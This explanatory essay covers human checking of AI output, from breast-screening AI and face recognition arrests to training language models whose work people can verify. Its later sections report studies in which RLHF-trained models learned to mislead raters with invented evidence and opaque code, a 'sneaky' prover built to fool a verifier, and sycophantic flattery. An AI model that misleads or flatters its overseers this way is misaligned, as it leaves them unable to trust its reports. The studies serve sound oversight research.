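|---|---|---|
| Second reader | The AI replaces one of the two people, and arbitrators settle disagreements | Arbitrators get more cases and may dismiss correct warnings |
| Triage | A risk score determines how many people read the mammogram | A cancer with a low score gets less attention |
| Assistant | Readers see the AI's marks or score before they decide | Readers follow wrong advice |
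| Extra reader | The AI can send cases that both readers cleared for another look | The service gains work instead of saving it |

Researchers often estimate the effect of these options by running an AI system on old mammograms. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe one such study of 30,724 examinations in Norway, in which researchers estimated that triage could cut human reading by about 70% and miss only 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. But such estimates assume that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as before. Radiologists may read differently when they know an AI has sorted the cases, so a trial is needed to confirm the estimates.

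### The MASAI trial

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which used AI both to triage mammograms and to assist the radiologists reading them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, four sites in south-west Sweden randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each of the roughly 7% that scored 10.

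The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the program hid its marks on suspicious areas, and they were told to turn the marks on at the end of each reading. They therefore searched the image themselves before learning where the AI had found something, although they already knew how suspicious it had rated the whole mammogram. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists, hoping they would miss fewer cancers in the high-risk group and raise fewer false alarms in the low-risk group.

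*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. In the table, sensitivity is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

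| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with seven more false positives. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. That met the trial's goal of showing that AI support was no more than 20% worse, but it doesn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers.

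The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind that most often leads to needless treatment. Results from the next screening round would help to show how many of the extra cancers had been found earlier because of AI.

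MASAI tested the procedure as a whole, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the scores, the delayed marks or the second reading of high-risk cases. The radiologists also knew which group each woman belonged to. All four sites used the same AI program and make of X-ray machine, and recalled few women by international standards.

The radiologists' growing experience with AI may also have helped. Among the first 80,000 women, AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than standard reading, and by the end of the trial the difference was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to reading with AI and came to trust it more as they learned what further tests had found in the women they recalled. The rise could also be due to chance.

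The radiologists still often overruled the AI. They had instructions to recall every woman in the program's extra-high-risk group, roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of the group. This kept false positives low, but the recall rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the radiologists dismissed the right warnings.

### Correct warnings that readers dismissed

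*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) counted the correct AI warnings that readers dismissed. The researchers used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and knew which women had developed cancer over the following 39 months. They kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader's with that of an AI tool from Google, some of whose staff co-wrote the paper. Pairs of specialists then arbitrated as they would in practice, with the AI's boxes drawn on the images.

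The table shows the share of cancers for which at least one reader, human or AI, flagged the woman for recall, and the share for which she was still recalled after arbitration.

| When the cancer came to light | Two people: before | Two people: after | Person and AI: before | Person and AI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screening (352 cancers) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screenings (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
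| At the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, a person and the AI together picked up more than twice as many of the later cancers as two people did, but arbitration removed most of that advantage. After arbitration, the person and the AI were about as accurate as two human readers. This approach needed 46% fewer initial readings but sent 53% more cases to arbitration.

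The arbitrators dismissed 2,400 of the AI's warnings. Of these, 2,307 were false alarms, which was 74% of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. The other 93, about one in 26 of the dismissed warnings, were for women who had cancer or later developed it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 appeared before the next screening, and 52 were found at that screening. Among the women the arbitrators recalled, about one in five had cancer or developed it during the follow-up. The arbitrators were good at picking out the more suspicious cases, but they dismissed some warnings that could have led to earlier treatment.

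Not all of the 93 were failures to recognise good evidence. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of these women. The AI had marked the right place in 44, although in 20 of those it had also marked places where there was no cancer. In another four it had marked one tumour and missed a second. In the remaining 36 it had marked only the wrong place. A reader who looked inside the box in those cases would have been right to find nothing there, even though the woman had cancer or would develop it. Counting only whether the AI's recommendation was right would make the AI and its evidence look better than they were.

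Arbitrators also dismissed warnings because of earlier mammograms, as in Aberdeen. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the AI had not analysed, and in about two-thirds of those cases the arbitrators said that these images had changed their decision. Giving an AI system the earlier images may not solve the problem. In the Norwegian study that Yao and Chae describe, doing so made no significant difference to a system's accuracy.

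Sometimes people see nothing suspicious even when the mark is in the right place. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* looked at 120 interval cancers in Norway to which an AI system had given its highest risk score. The researchers ran the AI on these mammograms afterwards, so nobody had dismissed its marks at the time. It marked the right place in 93 cases. Four radiologists, who knew that cancer had appeared later, still judged 37 of those 93 to be negative and considered only 13 to be clear misses.

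In those 37 mammograms, the AI may have detected a signal that people cannot perceive. Some of the marks may also have been in the right place by luck. A mammogram shows each breast from two angles, and the AI marked the cancer correctly in both views in only 26 of the 120 cases.

When a reader can see nothing abnormal in the area the AI has marked, a clearer outline won't help. For these cases, Warren and colleagues suggest offering some women extra imaging or an earlier follow-up appointment, which would add new evidence without recalling everyone the AI flags. For marks that readers can assess, they suggest showing the type of abnormality detected and the AI's confidence in each box. They also suggest telling readers afterwards which women had cancer. They haven't tested whether any of these changes would keep more correct warnings from being dismissed.

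### When the AI's advice is wrong

Readers who dismissed fewer warnings would also be more exposed to the AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The supposed AI suggested the right category for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and then the wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives results for all three levels of experience.

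| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | About 80% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | About 80% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82% | 45.5% |

Experience protected the radiologists only partly. But the table doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did, because the left-hand figures include help from correct advice, and unaided radiologists might have scored lower than 80%. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always lead to a wrong decision about recall, and an AI that is wrong on 30% of its suggestions is unusually bad.

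A more recent experiment recorded where readers looked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer, and they looked at these images less. Too many marks also slowed readers down. They took 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds over cases with none.

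These results don't contradict MASAI. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and relying on it lowers readers' sensitivity for those 10 by 32 percentage points. Readers then miss about three more cancers. If the AI's correct marks raise their sensitivity for the other 90 by 10 points, they find nine more. Screening with AI can therefore find more cancers overall even if readers get worse at finding the ones the AI misses. Those losses are still worth reducing, and a screening service can measure them by planting known cancers that the AI has missed among the cases readers check.

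Delaying the AI's marks, as MASAI does, is one way to reduce the losses. A reader who has already searched the whole image is less likely to overlook an area just because the AI left it unmarked. The risk score is still a weak point, because if a cancer gets a score of 3, the only radiologist who reads the mammogram starts out believing that cancer is unlikely.

### How liability affects disagreement

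A radiologist who overrules an AI also has to think about how a court would judge the decision. In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues had 282 people act as jurors in a simulated malpractice case. About 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the images once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read them twice.

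Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on other simulated cases that Bernstein's group published in *NEJM AI*. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, 72.9% of the mock jurors sided with the patient, and when the missed finding was a lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient's family. Jurors ruled against the radiologist less often if the AI had also missed the problem, or if they learned the AI's error rate.

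Cases like these reach court only because the patient came to harm, so jurors don't see the false alarms that the radiologist correctly dismissed. In Warren and colleagues' data, readers correctly dismissed about 25 warnings for each one they should have heeded. Telling jurors how often the AI raises false alarms gives them some of the missing context.

Liability could therefore push doctors to agree with the AI even when its evidence is weak. A radiologist who recalls a woman because of a false alarm puts her through an unnecessary test but is unlikely to be sued, while dismissing a correct warning could end the radiologist's career. Bernstein told Bettelheim he worries that doctors will order more scans to protect themselves. That is plausible, but his experiments measured how jurors react, not what doctors do.

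The American Medical Association wants new laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product harms a patient, and to make companies disclose how well their products perform. Without waiting for these laws, hospitals can record the radiologist's verdict before the AI's result appears, and the reason for any later disagreement. The records would show a court that the radiologist had considered the warning. A second reading may also make a radiologist look more careful to jurors, but that doesn't show that it finds more tumours, and the same person reading twice doesn't provide an independent second opinion.

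### Why comparing two photographs is a weak check

A face recognition search compares one picture, such as a still from a security camera, with every photograph in a database and returns the closest matches. An officer then puts the picture beside one of the matches and decides whether they show the same person. This seems an ideal use of shared perception, because the officer can see both pictures and people compare faces all the time.

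However, the officer's comparison isn't independent of the search. The search returned the photograph because the face resembles the one in the still, so the officer should expect a close resemblance even if the match is wrong. Pictures of two strangers chosen at random usually look different, but a search through millions of pictures may find a stranger who looks like the person in the still.

In an invented example, police search a database of 10 million photographs with a system that makes one false match in every million comparisons. The expected number of false matches is:

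10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the offender is in the database and the system finds him, the police have about 11 matches, and each has about a 9% chance of being right. If he is not in the database, all ten or so matches are innocent people. A company could truthfully advertise this system as wrong only once in a million comparisons, but an officer can't tell from that figure alone how likely a particular match is to be right.

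The false-match rate may also differ between groups. If it is ten times as high for one group, a search through 10 million photographs of people from that group would return about 100 lookalikes. A stricter threshold would return fewer but miss more offenders, especially when the still is blurred. Some systems always return a fixed number of candidates, so they list lookalikes even when the offender isn't in the database.

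The same software provides much stronger evidence when the police already have a short list of suspects. Suppose someone entered a building with a key that only 100 people have. Comparing the still with photographs of all 100 would produce an average of one false match in every 10,000 such investigations. The police drew up the list without using anyone's face, so the resemblance is new information.

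### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. A face recognition search using a still from the shop's security video had returned his old driving licence photograph. The police put this photograph in a line-up of six, and a security contractor for the shop, who had seen only the video and not the theft itself, picked him out.

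The computer match and the apparent eyewitness identification both depended on the same video. The search found a man who looked like the thief in the video, and the contractor then chose the photograph that looked most like that thief. Her choice could not correct the search's mistake, because she was judging the same resemblance.

The police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The New York Times reported in 2020 that he had posted a video from his car around the time of the theft, which the police could have found if they had looked for an alibi. The document that gave detectives his name carried a warning that it was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. Such a warning achieves little if detectives can satisfy it with another comparison of faces.

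Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result. They also need independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before they can put someone identified by a search in a photo line-up. The settlement requires training on the technology's risks and an audit of cases since 2017 in which the police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

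The restriction on line-ups addresses what went wrong in this case. If Detroit had banned only arrests based on a search alone, the contractor's choice would have counted as the additional evidence needed for an arrest.

### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

European law instead requires more people to check the match. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output. Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, typically at a distance, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

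The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates. EU or national law can also waive the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A wrong match can be especially harmful in these areas. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027.

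Having two officers check adds less protection than it seems to if both only compare the photographs. If each officer wrongly accepts 40% of lookalikes, 16% (0.4 × 0.4) will get past both when the officers' mistakes are independent, and 40% when they make the same mistakes. The true figure is probably well above 16%, because a lookalike who fools one officer is likely to fool the other.

Double reading of mammograms has a similar limitation, because both readers look at the same images. It works well anyway because each reader searches the whole mammogram and can notice something the other overlooked. An officer with only a still image and a lookalike has much less to search. Article 14(5) requires the two people to check separately, which at least prevents the second from simply approving the first one's decision. A police force could go further and require one of the two to look for evidence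 other than the face.

### Evidence that the AI did not select

The value of a further check depends on how much more likely it is to support a correct match than a wrong one:

Odds after the check = odds before × (chance of a positive result if the match is right ÷ chance if it is wrong)

In the invented example, a search returned the offender and ten lookalikes, so the odds that any one match was right were 1 to 10. If officers comparing photographs accept 90% of correct matches and 40% of lookalikes, a positive comparison multiplies the odds by 2.25, which gives a probability of about 18%. The police could instead check phone records. If these place the offender's phone near the shop at the time in 90% of such cases, but an innocent lookalike's phone there in only 1%, a positive result multiplies the odds by 90 and raises the probability to 90%.

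The phone records help more because the search didn't select people by phone location. They would be weaker evidence if all the lookalikes worked on the shop's street, since innocent people's phones would then often be nearby. Even 90% leaves a one in ten chance of arresting the wrong person, so the police might need another piece of evidence.

When a mistake could do serious harm, the decision should therefore rest partly on evidence that the AI did not select. Breast screening already follows this rule before treatment. An AI mark on a mammogram can lead to a recall, but doctors confirm a cancer by examining tissue under a microscope, and the mark doesn't change how the tissue looks.

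| Decision | What the AI selected | Check that mostly repeats the selection | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a woman for breast cancer | A suspicious area on a mammogram | Another look at the marked area | A tissue sample |
| Arresting a suspect | A photograph that resembles the offender | A side-by-side comparison, or a line-up for someone who saw only the video | Phone records, fingerprints or stolen goods |

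The rule applies to the step that does the harm, so people can still use the AI's output as a lead. A search through 10 million photographs may give detectives a name they would never have found, and they can investigate that person without making an arrest. A recall is also hard on the woman, but far less so than surgery, so a screening service can recall several healthy women for each cancer it finds.

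Mistakenly sending a woman home can harm her as much as mistakenly treating her. No tissue sample is taken after a negative result, so a screening service may learn that it dismissed a correct AI warning only when the cancer appears years later. It could find out sooner by offering extra imaging to a random sample of the women whose AI warnings its readers had dismissed. The imaging would not find every cancer, but the service could tell from the number found whether its readers were dismissing too many warnings.

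## Training models to produce work that people can check

Police officers and radiologists have to check their AI systems' output, but developers can also train a system to produce work that is easier to check. Zhu and colleagues measured error verifiability and found that ordinary post-training doesn't reliably do this. Part of the problem is that the reward often comes from people's ratings.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to score highly with the reward model. What this training rewards is approval:

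Approval rate = share right × (1 − wrongful overturn rate) + share wrong × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a model is rewarded when raters approve its answers. Half of its answers are right, and raters reject 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, so they approve 65% overall. If the model improves until 60% of its answers are right, approval rises to 70%. Approval, and therefore the reward, rises by the same amount if the model's accuracy stays at 50% but its wrong answers become convincing enough that raters reject only 50% of them.

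Raters may also reward agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering.

### Raters misled after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people judge a model less accurately after it has had this kind of training. They used two small models of the time, one that answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another that wrote programs. For the stories, 35 raters had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could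 run their own tests.

The researchers trained the story model with two reward models. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
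| Stories, general user preferences | +9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. The raters spent slightly longer on each program than before, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

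Later work casts doubt on how typical this result is. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, more than 85% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. The story model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could judge only how plausible an argument sounded.

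Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general user preferences as the reward. They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the original model learned so little, but not why its accuracy fell as the reward rose.

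Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the test with human raters. People did accept more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but those models are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. A developer can at least avoid making the problem worse by giving the reward model the evidence a careful person would need.

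### Training against a small verifier

When a program can check the final answer, developers can reward correctness instead of human approval. The answers improve, but the working may become unreadable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school arithmetic. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging those from less heavily trained versions.

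Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that were both correct and easy to check, so they added a second model to the training. The large model, called the prover, writes solutions. A small model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing in its initial training as the prover. The training runs in rounds:

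1. The researchers collect right and wrong solutions from the prover and train the verifier to tell them apart. They know the answer to every problem, so a program can label the solutions.
2. They train the prover in two roles, which its instructions specify. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
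3. They add solutions from both roles to the verifier's training data and start again from the original versions of both models.

A wrong solution that fools the verifier in one round becomes a training example in the next, so the same trick stops working. OpenAI says training is finished when the sneaky role can no longer produce wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for other solutions to the same problem. If the score is below average, the reward is always −1. If it is above average, the reward is the difference between the score and the average when the solution suits the role, and the negative of that difference when it doesn't. The table applies this rule to four invented solutions with an average score of 2.

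| Solution | Verifier's score | Difference from average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 4 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Right | 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Right | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the largest penalty goes to the wrong solution that the verifier found most convincing. RLHF would have given that solution the highest reward.

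One of OpenAI's examples shows how the sneaky solutions changed. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky solution multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. By the third round, it multiplied correctly but made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, so her father came out as 75 instead of 45, an error that a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss.

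Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They asked 75 people to judge a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions within 45 seconds each, and collected 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging solutions from the helpful role. By the end, they judged these solutions about as accurately as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems. The training therefore kept the solutions readable as the model improved, but did not make them easier to check than at the start.

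The results depended on the size of the verifier. When it was ten times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a similar model can too easily predict a large verifier's mistakes, though they hadn't tuned the settings for each size. A team using this method would have to find a suitable size by experiment.

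### Separating solving from explaining

Training a model to write readable solutions left it less accurate than training it for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the prover-verifier game improved accuracy only half as much. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives final accuracies of 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training.

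Kim and Lee try to avoid this drawback by giving the two jobs to different models. They first train a solver to get the right answer, even if its working is messy. They then train a translator to rewrite the solution in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator receives the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. As in the original game, the verifier learns from both.

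| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 school arithmetic problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. But the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage over the ordinary game. In Kim and Lee's version of that game, the model had no separate space to reason before writing its proof, and they acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. Their models were also small and old, and no people judged the translations. They say only that the text generally became shorter and more structured, which doesn't show that readers would catch more errors.

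This approach fits Fok and Weld's argument that a certificate needn't describe how a system found its answer. A translator can leave out the solver's false starts and write a different proof. But the translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. Kim and Lee's reward penalises translations that make a wrong answer more convincing than average, but it penalises unconvincing ones even more. Measuring how often readers catch the solver's errors after translation would therefore require a separate test.

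### Critiques of an output

Raters can also get help from a model that writes critiques. The rater reads an output and a list of its possible faults, checks each fault, and then gives a rating. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw critiques from a model trained to write them. Larger models were better at criticising their own work, and this skill improved more with size than summary writing did.

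A specific critique can give the rater checkable proof of an error. If it points out that 5 × 9 is 45, not 36, the rater can confirm the error at once. A critique can also point out something a summary left out, which checking the summary's citations would not reveal. But if the critic finds nothing wrong, the rater learns little, because the critic may have missed an error.

Critic models also invent faults. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites research on CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code, in which more comprehensive critiques included more invented problems. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

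Suppose that 10 of 100 outputs are wrong, and a critic finds faults in 8 of them but also invents faults in 18 of the 90 right ones. A rater who believes every critique will reject 80% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones, so 18 of the 26 outputs they reject will be right. Using those ratings as a reward teaches the model to avoid correct work that attracts false criticism. Raters should therefore confirm a fault before it affects the rating.

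### Combining human and AI ratings

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested ways for people and AI to share the work of rating factual accuracy. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and had high-quality raters establish which were accurate. They then built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid results that agreed with the most common verdict.

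The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. The majority verdict of several online workers without AI help was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, about 15% of the total, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

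The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among those that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller.

They then showed other workers different parts of the AI's fact-check. The table compares these workers' results on the 280 uncertain sentences with those of people who had no help.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
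|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate (79.3%, up from 71.3%) | No clear effect (64.0%, compared with 61.5%) |
| The AI's verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate (86%) | Less accurate |

Adding the AI's verdict and reasoning to the evidence helped most when the AI was right, but caused over-reliance when it was wrong. Quotations helped without causing detectable over-reliance. This agrees with Irons and colleagues' findings on retrieved passages and AI explanations. Even when the verdict is wrong, some of the quotations supporting it may be accurate and useful.

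With the quoted evidence and several ratings per sentence, people's majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Combining these verdicts with the AI's brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

The benefit of showing evidence disappeared with practice. In a later round, individual workers without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% at the start. Seeing the evidence no longer made workers more accurate on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the full fact-check with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Developers who give raters an AI assistant should keep comparing them with unaided raters as the raters become more skilled.

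Other tasks may offer less to gain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested the idea more widely and found that combining the two sets of judgements added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have added 8.9 points. A developer can estimate this maximum gain before building a system to divide the work, by having people and the AI rate the same sample.

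### Debates between two models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person reads both cases before deciding. The hope is that each side will expose the other's mistakes. Jain and colleagues tested a simple version with one turn each and no replies. One side wrote a fact-check arguing that a sentence was accurate, and the other wrote one arguing that it was inaccurate. Each fact-check included search results, quotations, reasoning and a verdict.

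The debate made no clear difference, whether the AI's original verdict was right or wrong. Showing people an argument for only one side had caused over-reliance. Adding the opposing argument seems to have removed the over-reliance, but the benefit disappeared too. People did significantly better with only the search results and quoted evidence. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the debate.

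A debate in which neither side can answer the other is a weak test. Kirchner and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with human judges, which had mixed results. In one, debates between people didn't help judges who had limited time. In another, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In a third, models trained only to be persuasive helped non-experts find the right answer.

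Most of these experiments used questions about stories, and the arguments consisted largely of verified quotations. Jain and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. The quotations may account for much of the benefit of debate, since a judge who hasn't read the story learns from them whichever side wins.

Debate can also make a settled question look open. Suppose one side quotes a city archive that dates a bridge to 1932, and the other quotes an anonymous blog that dates it to 1934. The two cases may be equally long and well written even though the archive is the better source. A judge who can't assess the sources may choose the side that writes better, so developers should test debates in which the stronger arguer has the wrong answer.

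### Checkable or only persuasive

The main objection to all this training is that work that looks checkable to a weak reader may only be more persuasive. One of Kirchner and colleagues' experiments shows this can happen. They trained the prover to maximise only the verifier's score, and continued each round until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. The verifier learned from these solutions and became somewhat harder to fool, but in a small pilot study people got no better at judging the prover's work.

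The full game guards against this by checking every answer and by training the verifier on deliberately misleading solutions, but the people who will read the model's work have not seen those solutions. In the pilot, people became worse at judging solutions from the sneaky role as the rounds went on, as the objection predicts. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, because its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or grown tired.

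The larger human test partly addresses this concern. Half the solutions were wrong, so anyone persuaded to accept all of them would have scored 50%, and persuasion alone could not have made people more accurate over the rounds. However, the model made those mistakes in its helpful role, where it was not rewarded for misleading anyone. The result is therefore reassuring about a model that makes ordinary mistakes, but much less so about one that has learned to hide them.

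Developers can distinguish the two effects by separately measuring how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. The figures below are hypothetical and assume that half the outputs are right.

| | Before training | After training that makes outputs more persuasive | After training that makes outputs easier to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 80% | 95% | 90% |
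| Wrong outputs accepted | 40% | 60% | 25% |
| Overall approval | 60% | 77.5% | 57.5% |
| Correct judgements | 70% | 67.5% | 82.5% |

A developer who looked only at approval would choose the persuasive model and reject the one whose work people judge most accurately. The test should include wrong outputs written to mislead, such as those from a sneaky prover, and readers who took no part in the training. Looking inside the model cannot yet replace this test. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own models.

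This test, like the prover–verifier game, requires problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on such problems will also write checkable work where nobody knows the answer, but they didn't test this. Formal proofs avoid this difficulty because a program checks them, and persuasive writing has no effect on it. Readers still need outside evidence to check a historical claim or a medical opinion.
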